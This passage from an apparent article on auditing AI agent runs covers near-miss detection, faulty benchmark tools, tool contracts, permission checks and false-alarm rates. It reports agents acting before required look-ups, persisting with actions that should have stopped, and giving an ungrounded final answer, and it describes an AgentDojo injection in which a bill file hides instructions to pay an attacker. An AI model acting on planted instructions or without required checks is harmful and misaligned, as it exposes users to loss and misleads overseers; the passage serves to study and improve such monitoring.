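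All of these rates depend on step 3 of the method, the search for an equivalent look-up. Rabinovich and colleagues tried two ways to do this search. In the first, a language model reads the earlier tool results and decides whether they contain the information. In the second, a language model writes a search program once, and the program then runs on every record without a model. To compare the two, one author annotated about 400 runs by hand, 200 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 200 from Kimi-K2.5.

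| Search method | Claude's runs: precision | Claude's runs: recall | Kimi's runs: precision | Kimi's runs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Direct search by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Direct search by GPT-5.1-Codex | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The code from Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes. The code from GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but it flagged about 34 of Claude's runs and 40 of Kimi's, when only 14 in each set were near misses. In the other flagged runs, the agent had made a suitable look-up that the code failed to find. Using this code alone would have given a near-miss rate of 17–20% of all runs, when the true rate was 7%.

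So the measured rate can change by a factor of almost three depending on which model writes a few search functions. Nobody could tell this from the flags alone. The errors were found because somebody had read the runs. But a search program is short and stays the same for every run, so a programmer who notices the false alarms can fix it once.

The perfect score also deserves some caution. It rests on only 28 near misses, so a true miss rate of up to about 10% would be compatible with it. Only one person annotated the runs, so we don't know how often a second annotator would have agreed. The researchers also chose Claude's code because it did best on the annotated runs, then used it for all six agents, although nobody had annotated the runs of the other four.

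The two search methods apply different standards. According to the published prompts, a model that searches directly should piece the answer together from several tool results and return whatever fragments it finds, while a model that writes the search code should take the answer from a single result. An agent that had gathered the facts from two look-ups could therefore count as informed under the first method but not the second.

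Most of the near misses involved changes to flights. The policy allows the agent to book only flights with the status "available", and agents often changed a reservation without checking the new flight's status. They could have checked it with the status tool or by searching for available flights on the route. Agents skipped the status tool more often than any other. Rabinovich and colleagues had added it and another look-up tool to the benchmark so that agents could obtain everything the policy required, so the near-miss rate partly reflects these additions.

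In other near misses, agents charged or refunded the payment method stored in the old reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's account. This can go wrong even when the customer is honest, because the card may have been removed since the booking.

### The right record, and a current one

A look-up is useful only if it concerns the right record. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. If the agent reads the amount of one charge, $49.99, and refunds another, it hasn't established the amount of the charge it refunded, even if that is also $49.99. The paper's test, SafeActBench, has 656 tasks in six fields, including customer service and healthcare. Each task lists the facts that the agent must establish before each write call. A program, with no model judge, then checks whether the agent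 obtained each fact about the right record and in its current state.

The test also covers more recent models than *Near-Miss* does. On the 131 tasks that require a single write call, agents that attempted the call did so too early in 37–67% of runs. The figure was 39% or 43% for Claude Opus 5, depending on the software around the model, and 46% or 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents finished the required look-ups before acting, they got the action right in at least 93% of runs for nine of the ten combinations of model and software.

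These figures aren't comparable with the 8–17% for the airline tasks, and they don't show that agents have got worse. A typical single-action task in SafeActBench requires six look-ups, and a run is counted if the agent misses even one. The count also includes runs that ended badly, which the definition of a near miss excludes. The agents don't see the list of required facts, so acting early doesn't necessarily break a rule they were given.

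The program appears to be accurate. Reviewers read 300 runs and disagreed with 3 of its 150 positive verdicts and 2 of its 150 negative ones. In an earlier trial, a fault in how the program handled dates, repaired before this review, caused it to reject four runs in which the agent had established the facts by a valid alternative route.

Lin and colleagues also took 43 tasks and made one decisive record permanently unavailable in each, so that the right course was to stop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still attempted the action in 47–53% of runs. The researchers then had the requester claim that somebody had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. Unlike in the case of the clinic's patient and his Gold membership, this made the agents less willing to act, and the share of runs with an attempt fell to between 14% and 23%.

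## Checking whether the tools report what they did

The T-shirt check flags the agent in the invented run because the agent wrote 11 and the product tool had returned 10. The check doesn't test whether 10 is right. A dynamic check on the agent assumes the tool result is correct, so if the tool is wrong, the check can pass an agent that misinformed the customer or flag one that did its job.

### A faulty tool in the invented run

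In step 7, the cancellation tool returns the order with the status "cancelled", and in step 8 the agent tells the customer that the order is cancelled. Suppose the tool sends that reply without changing the database. A check that compares step 8 with step 7 would pass, and the shop would still ship the order. If the customer writes back a minute later, the agent looks up the order and finds it "pending". A check that compares the agent's earlier message with this result would flag the message as false, although the agent accurately repeated what the tool returned.

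A tool can also ignore an argument. If the agent sends the customer's real reason for cancelling but the tool always stores "ordered by mistake", a check that reads the reason from the order record will attribute the tool's error to the agent.

A tool that skips a precondition check can hide an agent's mistake. Suppose the cancellation tool is described as returning an error for any order that isn't pending, but its code never checks the status. An agent that cancels a delivered order without looking it up gets a success message, and its report to the customer matches that message. A check on the agent's report would therefore miss the mistake, though the static rule for pending orders would still flag the missing look-up.

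Final-state grading may not catch a broken cancellation tool either. If the write calls that produce τ-bench's expected database go through the same tool, the order stays "pending" in both the expected database and the agent's, and the run passes.

AgentRx has no category for a tool that returns wrong data without reporting an error. Barke and colleagues define its "system failure" label to require an explicit sign of a connection problem, such as a timeout. The judge can therefore only mark the failure "inconclusive" and create its own category.

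### Three comparisons and the records they need

| Comparison | Question in the invented run | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent against tool result | Does the number in the agent's message match the product result? | the run |
| One tool result against another | Does a new look-up also show the order as "cancelled"? | a run with both results, or access to the tools for extra calls |
| Tool result against stored data | Does the database show the order as "cancelled"? | copies of the data from just before and just after the call |

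Comparing what the agent says with the tool result finds only the agent's mistakes, and agents often repeat a tool's mistakes. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) planted faults in simulated tools and tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a list with one item missing. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked.

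Comparing two tool results can expose a faulty tool without access to its database. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use a simple identity for counts. Applied to the T-shirts, it is:

available + not available = all variants

With a working tool, this gives 10 + 2 = 12. If the tool ignores the availability filter, each of the three queries returns 12, and 12 + 12 ≠ 12. The identity can't detect a tool that wrongly lists one available shirt as unavailable, because 9 + 3 is also 12.

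Such faults are common outside test environments. Dip and colleagues found at least one in 11 of 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs query a database). Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. The extra queries have to run soon after the original one, since the data may change and give a later audit different numbers. For write tools, Dip and colleagues suggest checking that a later read returns what the agent wrote, but they didn't test this.

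The stored data show directly whether a write happened. But a run doesn't include them, so someone has to save them separately.

Comparing the agent's claim with the stored data, without checking the tool result, can show that a task failed but not whether the agent or a tool was at fault. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* makes this comparison for AppWorld, a test with simulated personal apps, and counts 1,425 runs in which the agent recorded "success" but tests of the final data failed.

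### A contract for each tool

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited the write tools of four test environments. For three of the four, they wrote a *contract* for each tool, a file that turns the tool's description into conditions a program can test. It lists the preconditions, the promised effects, the data that must stay unchanged, the arguments that must affect the result, and the reply that signals success. Each condition either cites the text it comes from or is marked as an assumption. A person or a language model has to write the conditions, and if they misread the description, the contract will be wrong.

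Test environments simplify reality on purpose, and the audit accepts any simplification that the agent can read about. It doesn't accept one that is documented only in a source code comment, because the agent never receives the comment.

One contract covers the τ²-bench telecom tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. The tool's description requires the line to be active. The contract tests the line's status and also requires the tool to return an error and change nothing if the line isn't active.

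### Five source-code checks and a live probe

The audit's checking program has two parts. One scans a tool's source code, without running it, for five suspicious patterns:

- a function that changes data and returns a fixed success message
- a test that a programmer has disabled by turning it into a comment
- an argument that the code uses only in a log line or in the text of the reply
- a test that treats a meaningful "no" or 0 as if the agent had left the argument out
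- one half of a pair, such as booking and cancelling, that never touches a field the other half writes

A match is only a possible problem for a person to review. A fixed success message, for example, does no harm if the function always makes the change first.

The other part runs the tool:

1. It starts a fresh copy of the environment and takes a snapshot of the data.
2. It picks arguments from the snapshot that satisfy the preconditions, or that deliberately break one.
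3. It calls the tool.
4. It takes a second snapshot and evaluates the contract on the two snapshots, the arguments and the reply.

For the telecom tool, the program picked a suspended line and requested 40 GB of extra data. The tool returned a success message, the line's extra data rose from 0 to 40 GB, and a new draft bill for $80 appeared. The reply matched the stored data, so the fault could be found only by checking against the contract, which required an error. In the source code, a programmer had commented out the check on the line's status.

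Each condition gets one of three verdicts. *Violates* means the condition failed, and the program keeps the call and the change in the data as evidence. *Conforms* means the condition held in the probes. *Untestable* means the program couldn't evaluate the condition, usually because no probe reached the right situation. On τ²-bench, 96 of the 180 conditions were untestable.

### Why a person has to read the source

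A "violates" verdict can come from a bad contract or a bad probe. In one control test, the program booked a hotel twice, writing the same date with and without seconds. The stored data were identical, so the program concluded that the tool ignored the date. It also flagged a telecom tool that requires a reason for suspending a line but only writes it to a log. This is a defect if the tool's description promises to store the reason, but Bellibatlu and colleagues left that question undecided. A person also has to judge whether the code or the description needs correcting.

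The source-code scan raised 23 flags on 49 tools. Fourteen flags pointed to a confirmed defect, and the other nine were false alarms. The scan found 14 of the 17 known defect sites, but this overstates its ability to find new ones, because the researchers modelled several of its patterns on defects they already knew.

The live probe raised few false flags. When the researchers planted defects, all 25 of its flags were correct, although it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. Its main weakness is that it misses many defects, so a "conforms" verdict is weak evidence that a tool works. Of 51 defects planted in real tools, it caught 11 and missed 33, and the other seven ended in errors or without a verdict. It caught 5 of 7 false success messages, but only 1 of 7 skipped preconditions and 4 of 21 ignored arguments. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a relevant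 condition but no probe revealed the defect. Some of the planted changes may have had no effect.

### What the audit found

The main audit covered 34 tools. Nine of them had a confirmed defect, counting all three MedAgentBench tools, which share one fault:

| Environment | Tools | With a confirmed defect | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (health records) | 3 | 3 | Reports a write that never happens |
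| τ²-bench (airline, retail, telecom) | 19 | 2 | Adds data to a suspended line; cancels a booking without releasing the seats |
| AgentDojo (attacks on agents) | 7 | 3 | Can't switch off a recurring payment; doesn't store the end of a car rental; never sends an invitation e-mail |
| MM-ToolSandbox (tasks with images) | 5 | 1 | Ignores the requested sort order |

The researchers included several tools they already knew to be faulty, so nine of 34 isn't a general failure rate. AgentDojo gives a better estimate because they eventually tested all 25 of its write tools. At least five didn't work as described, 17 passed, and three couldn't be tested.

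They had known about four of those five before the probe ran. They had not known about the fifth, a tool that cancels calendar events. According to its description, a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar. The tool does mark the event as cancelled in the stored data, but the two tools that list events don't check for the mark, so they still return the event. An agent that cancelled a meeting and then checked the calendar would wrongly conclude that the cancellation had failed.

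### Effects on benchmark scores

A faulty tool changes a score only if an agent triggers the fault and the grade depends on the result. In τ²-bench's full set of 2,285 telecom tasks, 1,135 have grades that depend on data the faulty refuelling tool can change. But none of the reference solutions triggers the fault, because they never refuel an inactive line.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore built 1,120 runs that suspend the line, refuel it and then reactivate it. The grader gave every run full marks, but all of them failed after the researchers repaired the tool. The experiment shows that the grader can reward a forbidden refuel, but nobody has measured how often real agents attempt one.

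The consequences are clearer for MedAgentBench, where an agent looks up patient data and orders tests or medication. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark's software passes only read requests to the records server, because restarting the server for each task would take about 90 seconds. For a write request, the software checks that the content is valid JSON and tells the agent that the request succeeded. The paper discloses this design, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The grader accepts a write as evidence only if that success message follows it.

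The published success rates on tasks that can involve a write range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. These rates measure whether the agent sent the right request, or correctly sent none. No record changed in any of those runs, so the rates don't measure whether a real server would have accepted the orders.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open-weight models on MedAgentBench 1,000 times. The agents sent 189 requests for services such as lab tests, and the server held none of them afterwards. When the researchers sent requests to the server directly, it rejected those addressed to one of the destinations the agents had used. Some of the agents' orders would therefore have failed, but the agents had received a success message for these too and had no sign that they needed correcting.

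### Faulty tools outside test environments

Many real tools also have descriptions that don't match their code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each tool's description with its code, without running the code, and found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%). Most often, the description included something that the code didn't do.

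People then reviewed 200 flagged tools and 200 that had passed. Eight of the flags were wrong, and five of the passed tools had a mismatch. If mismatches are equally common among all of the roughly 15,100 tools that passed, the method missed about 380.

An accurate description doesn't guarantee complete data either. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) tested 15 scientific resources that agents can reach through the ToolUniverse platform. A model proposed possible faults, and human reviewers checked 198 test cases and confirmed 91 silent failures, most often missing data. They traced 52 to the resource's own API and 25 to the software that connects it to the agent. One database left the organism out of its reply, although the database's website displayed it. An agent that repeated such a reply would pass a check against the tool result even though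 its answer was incomplete.

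## Why checks flag runs that broke no rule

A check can flag an agent that followed its policy. A model may have compiled a rule incorrectly, or a tool may have returned wrong data, but checks also raise false alarms when the rules and tools are sound. The code may misinterpret a sentence, or the customer's permission may appear in the run only as prose. The policy may be open to several readings when the check is written for only one, or a rule may apply where it serves no purpose. A correct flag can also mislead if the violation is irrelevant to the reader's question.

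### Numbers and words that the code misreads

The T-shirt check by Barke and colleagues counts the shirts in the tool result reliably, but it can take the wrong number from the agent's message. If no number comes directly before the word "available", the check uses the first number in the message.

Suppose 10 T-shirts are available and the agent writes, "For order 4512, 10 T-shirt options are available." The statement is correct, but no number comes directly before "available". The check therefore takes 4512, compares it with 10 and raises a flag. Other wordings cause similar errors:

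| Agent's message, with 10 T-shirts available | Number the check takes | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have 10 available T-shirt options." | 10 | pass | pass |
| "For order 4512, 10 T-shirt options are available." | 4512 | flag | pass |
| "Of our 12 T-shirt options, 10 are available." | 12 | flag | pass |
| "T-shirts ship in 10 days, and 11 options are available." | 10 | pass | flag |

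In the last row, the same fallback hides a real miscount.

The check can also compare the right number with the wrong product. It uses the most recent result from the product tool without testing which product that result describes. If a customer asks about T-shirts, then jackets, then T-shirts again, the agent may correctly repeat that 10 T-shirts are available, but the check would compare this 10 with the number of jackets. A reviewer could find the omission by comparing the code with the check's hint, which specifies the latest result for the T-shirt.

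The published guard condition limits the check to one step of one run, where it correctly raised a flag. The check would misfire if someone reused it on other runs. A model that writes new checks for every run may also choose the same fallback.

The check could instead collect every number in the message and flag the run only if none of them equals the count. This would remove both false alarms in the table, but it would also pass "11 available T-shirt options, delivered within 10 days", which the published check correctly flags. Using a language model to extract the number would probably handle more wordings, but it would require an extra model call and make the result less predictable.

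Yu and colleagues recorded a false alarm of this kind in AgentDojo's travel tasks. Their gate searched the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay" to test whether the user had asked for a change. One user asked the agent to "add an event", but "add" was not on the list, so the gate refused the requested call. Adding "add" to the list would fix this case, but the gate could still miss requests worded differently, such as "put it in my calendar".

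### Permission that exists only in the conversation

Even a perfect search for numbers and verbs doesn't help a check that never reads the customer's messages. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) measured how often checks limited to structured records miss violations and raise false alarms. They propose a form of insurance in which a company that provides an agent writes promises about the agent's behaviour as short programs and puts down a deposit. If a recorded run breaks a promise, the user receives a payout from the deposit. The company registers the promises on a blockchain, along with hashes (short fingerprints) of the records, so that later changes are detectable.

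In this scheme, a false alarm can trigger a payout for a violation that never happened. Hua and colleagues therefore restrict promises to what they call objective policies, such as "never send money to account 183509". This excludes policies that require interpretation, such as "never send money to people I don't like".

Each promise has the form φ(T; θ), where φ is the program, T is the recorded run and θ is a set of parameters, such as a list of permitted recipients. The same run and parameters always give the same verdict. Hua and colleagues wrote five types:

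| Type | What the program tests | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Each destructive call has prior permission that covers it. | the call and a matching permission |
| Scope | Each action stays within permitted limits. | arguments, stored data and changes in permission |
| Payment | Each payment goes to an approved merchant and stays under a cap. | merchant and amount |
| Recipients | Every recipient of outgoing data is on a list. | recipients and changes in permission |
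| Action limits | Counts, total amounts and repeated calls stay under their limits. | calls, arguments, results and amounts |

The researchers tested promises of these types on three benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 pairs of a task and an attack, and they counted each successful attack as a violation. For τ³-bench, they wrote 21 promises for the airline and 9 for the shop. ClawsBench has 60 office tasks with simulated services such as e-mail and file storage. The agents on the first two benchmarks were two small open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On ClawsBench, the agent was the larger GLM-5.2, which ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

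τ³-bench and ClawsBench don't label every policy violation, so Hua and colleagues had 388 runs annotated for this purpose. Three language models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, labelled each run, and the majority decided.

The researchers also extended the records on these two benchmarks. In τ³-bench, they gave the agent a tool for requesting permission, which stores the customer's answer together with the exact call it covers. In ClawsBench, they made every service log what it returned and which account had called it. The table gives results for the original and extended records:

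| Benchmark and agent | Runs with a violation | Caught, original | Caught, extended | False alarms, original | False alarms, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 94.4% | not tested | 7 of 97 | not tested |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | not tested | 9 of 97 | not tested |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
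| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| **All** | **709** | **63.6%** | **79.8%** | **20 of 298 (6.7%)** | **22 of 298 (7.4%)** |

The totals for the extended records reuse AgentDojo's original results. AgentDojo accounts for 427 of the 709 violating runs, so its results largely determine the overall detection rate. Checking its promises mostly means comparing a recipient with a list, which is easy for a program. On the other two benchmarks combined, the checks caught only 52 of 282 violating runs (18%) with the original records and 167 (59%) with the extended ones.

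Most of this improvement came from recording permission as data. In τ³-bench, promises that read the customer's stored approval caught violations in 136 runs, and promises that read a stored reason for cancelling caught them in 14. Another 81 violating runs went undetected because the records didn't show whether the agent's statements to the customer came from the customer or the tools.

The extended records didn't reduce false alarms. On ClawsBench, the number rose from three to five, presumably because the same promises could now check more calls. But the experiment wasn't a fair test of whether better records help, since 16 of the 22 false alarms occurred on AgentDojo, where the researchers hadn't changed the records.

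In 15 of those 16 runs, the user had authorised the recipient only in free text. One user asked the agent to e-mail hotel details to their wife and included her address in the request. The promise permitted only recipients in structured data that existed before the run, such as stored contacts. Her address wasn't in that data, so the check flagged an e-mail the user had explicitly requested.

Two of the 15 runs also contained real mistakes by the agent. In one, it sent money to the placeholder "UNKNOWN_IBAN" instead of an account number. In the other, it invited someone to a workspace using an invented e-mail address, which the simulator ignored. Hua and colleagues counted both runs as false alarms because they judged AgentDojo runs by whether an attack succeeded, and neither mistake was an attack.

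Counting whole runs can also hide false flags, because a violating run counts as a successful detection even if the flag itself was wrong. With the original records, the promises caught 49 violating runs on τ³-bench. In five of these, the flagged rule didn't match any rule that the labelling models had marked as broken.

### Permission by reference to a document

A check could avoid the false alarm about the wife's address by searching the user's messages as well. The gate from Yu and colleagues does this for payments in AgentDojo's banking tasks. It accepts an account number if the user named it or if it appears in the payment history. It still refused a legitimate payment when a user asked the agent to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". The account number was only in the file, so the user had authorised the payment without naming the recipient.

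Accepting account numbers from files would remove this false alarm but also let attacks through. In one AgentDojo attack, the same bill file contains hidden instructions to send money to the attacker. A check that tests only an account number's source can't distinguish the attacker's number from the biller's, since both come from the file. To distinguish them, the check would have to determine what the user meant by "the bill".

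How much this matters depends on the agent's job. Yu and colleagues measured the success of Gemma 4 26B on AgentDojo tasks without an attack, first without the gate and then with it:

| Tasks | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The travel and banking differences are small enough to be chance. The large loss in Slack occurs because its tasks often require the agent to open a link or message a channel that it found while reading. These figures measure lost task success, not false alarms, but they show that an auditor who applied the same rule about named recipients to stored Slack runs could expect it to flag many legitimate messages.

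### Policies that leave a question open

The remaining 7 of the 22 false alarms in the study by Hua and colleagues came from unclear policies:

| What the agent did | What the check required | Why it may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Posted to one page of a website that the user had named | permission for that page | The user's permission may cover the whole site. |
| Moved five reservations from business to economy | payment for bags above economy's free allowance | The policy doesn't cover bags already on a reservation. |
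| Shared a file outside the company without opening it | a look at the contents first | The user had chosen the file by name. |
| Archived two small chat channels | a separate information request for each channel | The agent had read the member counts and recent messages. |
| Repeated a request more than three times (three runs) | at most three identical requests | The rule is meant for agents stuck in a loop. |

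The flight case shows how a programmer can fill a gap in a policy without noticing. The policy doesn't require any free bags to become paid after a downgrade, and the benchmark's reference solution changes only the cabin. But economy passengers get fewer free bags, so it seems natural that some bags should become paid.

For the chat channels, the policy is less ambiguous than the table suggests. It requires the agent to verify before a destructive action, and the agent did, but the check accepted only one method of verification. The search code in the near-miss study had a similar fault, since it missed look-ups that supplied the same information.

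The three repetition cases also differ. One agent reread a list of labels while it was creating labels, which is reasonable because the list kept changing. Another agent reread a document several times around a single edit. The third agent listed the same files four times although nothing had changed in between, which exceeds the limit as written.

Two human annotators counted the second case as a real violation, so at least one of the 22 false alarms may be correct. The ClawsBench labels are generally weak. In a sample of 30 runs, the annotators found five violations, and the three models identified only one of them by majority vote. On τ³-bench, the models and the annotators agreed on 27 of 30 runs, so those labels are more trustworthy.

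### One yes or several

The requirement to get a customer's confirmation shows how much a single unclear sentence can affect a violation rate. Suppose a τ²-bench airline customer wants to move a reservation to economy and add a bag. The agent lists both changes, the customer says yes, and the agent makes two write calls. Yu and colleagues consider two readings of the policy:

- *One yes per write call*: the first call uses up the customer's yes. The second call is a violation because the agent didn't ask again.
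- *One yes per batch*: the customer agreed to both changes after the agent had described them, so neither call is a violation.

They measured the share of write calls that broke their hand-written rules under each reading, with Gemma 4 26B as the agent:

| Runs | One yes per write call | One yes per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, with the gate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
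| Retail, no gate | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, with the gate | 6.9% | 5.3% |

Without the gate, about 104 of the 353 airline calls and 105 of the 611 retail calls are violations only under the strict reading. A strict check would wrongly flag those 104 airline calls if the airline meant one yes to cover a batch, while a lenient check would miss them all if the airline meant each call to need its own yes.

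The gate reduces violations under both readings. Yu and colleagues also counted the runs that completed the task without breaking any rule in the hand-written set, and here the choice of reading changes the conclusion. Under the strict reading, the gate raised this share in retail from 41.0% to 47.8%, a statistically significant gain. Under the batch reading, the share was already 47.1% without the gate, and the gain of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

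Yu and colleagues think the policy's wording supports the strict reading. The case is stronger for the retail policy, which requires confirmation before "any action" that updates the database, than for the airline policy, which uses the plural "any actions". Neither policy specifies whether a customer can approve several changes at once.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 109 calls that the gate's rules would have refused in otherwise successful runs, and judged that the policy permitted 57 of them. In 48 of those 57, the disagreement was about whether one yes could cover several calls.

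AgentRx's confirmation check is also closer to the lenient reading. Its criteria don't limit a user's yes to one call, so both calls in the example could pass. Two auditors who used these two published checks could therefore report very different violation rates for the same runs.

Under the strict reading, a call uses up the customer's confirmation even if it fails. In one run with the gate switched on, a customer confirmed a booking, but the booking call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and the gate blocked the second attempt. The agent then transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend blocking the retry, arguing that an agent that keeps retrying can drift away from what the customer approved.

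That is a sensible precaution in a gate, but an audit can be more precise because both calls are in the record. A program could compare them and raise a flag only if the flight, the passengers or the price had changed. The airline has to decide whether one confirmation covers a batch of actions, because better code can't settle that. Until it does, the most informative report gives the rate under each interpretation.

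### Rules that apply to too many cases

The compiled rule that blocked cabin upgrades for basic economy was too broad because it left out an exception. A rule can also be too broad because it applies regardless of how much is at stake.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a related kind of check, which examines an agent's design before anyone runs it. Many developers build agents as a workflow, a diagram in which each step is a model call, a tool call, a choice between branches or a decision by a person. The program reads this diagram from the developer's code and tests it for faults, such as a step that leads nowhere.

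One check tests whether a workflow contains any human step. Xavier and colleagues applied it to 18 workflows, and it flagged 10. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical faults, so this isn't an estimate of how often real workflows lack human approval. They considered one flag a false positive because the workflow did low-risk work that arguably needed no human oversight.

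They report a precision of 75% for this check, but the calculation leaves out flags that they classed as "arguable". With one false positive, a precision of 75% implies three correct flags:

3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

The other six of the ten flags must therefore have been arguable. Only three flags, or 30%, were clearly right.

The check has this problem because it has no guard condition, so it requires a human step whether the workflow pays out money or suggests slogans. Agentproof also has a narrower version, for which the developer lists the sensitive tools. This version removes all human steps from the diagram and tests whether the agent can still get from the start to one of those tools. If it can, the program reports the path that reaches the tool without human approval.

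The narrower check would not flag a workflow that only suggests slogans, because that workflow has no sensitive tools. It would flag a workflow in which a person approves every newsletter but the agent issues refunds on its own, because the agent can reach the refund tool without approval. The broad check misses this fault because the workflow contains a human step. A more specific check can reduce both false alarms and misses, provided the list of sensitive tools is complete.

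A check that requires human approval in every recorded run would flag a run in which a customer only asked about T-shirts. It would not flag that run if it applied only when the agent issued a refund above a certain amount.

Agentproof can also raise false alarms by misidentifying human steps. In LangGraph, one of the four development frameworks it supports, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in the step's name. It would treat a step called "manager_approval" as a model call, and could then report that the workflow has no human approval step. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for points where the workflow pauses, which should be more reliable than names.

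Agentproof also tests rules about the order of steps on every path through the diagram. Some of these paths can never occur, for example because two branches depend on contradictory conditions. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause false positives but didn't measure how many. Checks on recorded runs avoid this problem because they cover only the path the agent took.

A check can flag a step that a developer built on purpose, such as a dead end that stops the agent after an error. Agentproof lets developers exclude individual steps from its checks, which stops the repeated alarms. But if someone later changes the workflow and forgets to remove the exclusion, it can hide a real fault.

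### Correct flags that point to the wrong problem

A flag can also be correct but irrelevant to the person reading it. AgentRx tries to find the mistake that made a run fail, so a violation elsewhere in the run can lead its judge to a misleading diagnosis. Barke and colleagues describe two examples.

The first involved Flash, Microsoft's system for troubleshooting cloud incidents. A database query failed because of a problem with the database's endpoint, the address that receives queries, so the correct diagnosis was a system failure. But most of the log entries concerned the query itself, such as whether the agent had used one of the prepared queries and chosen the right group of servers. These entries drew attention to how the agent had called the tool rather than to the infrastructure.

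Barke and colleagues don't establish whether those flags were wrong or correct but irrelevant. To address the problem, they offer an optional stage in which a language model removes checks that are likely to be false positives. This should help with wrong flags, but a correct flag about a badly chosen query would probably survive the filter and could still mislead the judge about why the query failed.

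The other case came from Magentic-One, the team of agents that browse the web and handle files. The agent that coordinates the team wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned its next steps as if it had the file. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the agent, which then gave a final answer with no basis in what it had found. AgentRx attributed the failure to the safety filter, although the run had already gone wrong when the agent assumed it had the PDF.

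For an auditor, a violation is relevant even if it didn't cause the run to fail. If an agent cancels an order without confirmation and the run later fails because of a database outage, the missing confirmation doesn't explain the failure, but it still violates the policy. A reviewer who marked the flag as a false positive would lower the check's measured precision, and a programmer might then loosen a check that had worked correctly.

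One mistake can cause several flags later in a run, which can mislead an auditor who counts flags. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it has downloaded a file may cite the file, summarise it and base its final answer on it. Separate checks could correctly flag all three steps, even though the steps stem from the same mistaken belief. A run with ten flags may therefore contain fewer independent mistakes than a run with three.

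## How many false alarms to expect and how flags are reviewed

A check that misfires once in a hundred uses sounds accurate. But an audit applies many checks to every run, and a single misfire flags a run in which the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose n checks apply to a clean run and each misfires with probability p, independently of the others. The run escapes a flag only if all n checks get it right, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-positive rate for whole runs is therefore

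1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of n checks independently has a p = 1% chance of misfiring, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% for n = 15 and 26% for n = 30. Only checks whose guard condition returned 1 count towards n, because a skipped check can't misfire. A check that applies at ten steps counts ten times.

### How many flags are right

The share of correct flags also depends on how common violations are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a violation and the checks catch 80 of them:

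| False-positive rate | Clean runs flagged | All flagged runs | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 234 | 314 | 25% |
| 14% | 126 | 206 | 39% |
| 6.7% | 60 | 140 | 57% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 82% |

Hua and colleagues measured the 6.7% in the third row for their insurance promises, with the original records. For 30 independent checks to have a combined false-alarm rate that low, each check could misfire only about once in 430 uses.

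AgentRx's annotators needed 20 minutes per run for τ-bench. At that rate, reading the 314 flagged runs in the first row would take about 105 hours, and the 140 in the third row about 47. Confirming a single flag should be quicker, since those annotators marked every failure in a run.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) gives limits for a similar problem. It describes Tricorder, a system that shows programmers automatic warnings about their code changes. A warning is an "effective false positive" if the programmer does nothing about it, so a correct warning counts as one if nobody understands it, and a mistaken warning doesn't if it prompts an improvement. Tricorder's checks must keep effective false positives below 10%, and Google allows none from checks that can stop a program from compiling.

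To keep false alarms under 10% of flags in the example above, the checks could flag no more than 8 of the 900 clean runs. With 30 independent checks, each could wrongly flag only about one clean run in 3,400. An auditor can probably tolerate a higher rate, because reading flags is the auditor's job, whereas a warning interrupts a programmer during other work. But if three flags in four are wrong, a reviewer may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

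### Misfires come in clusters

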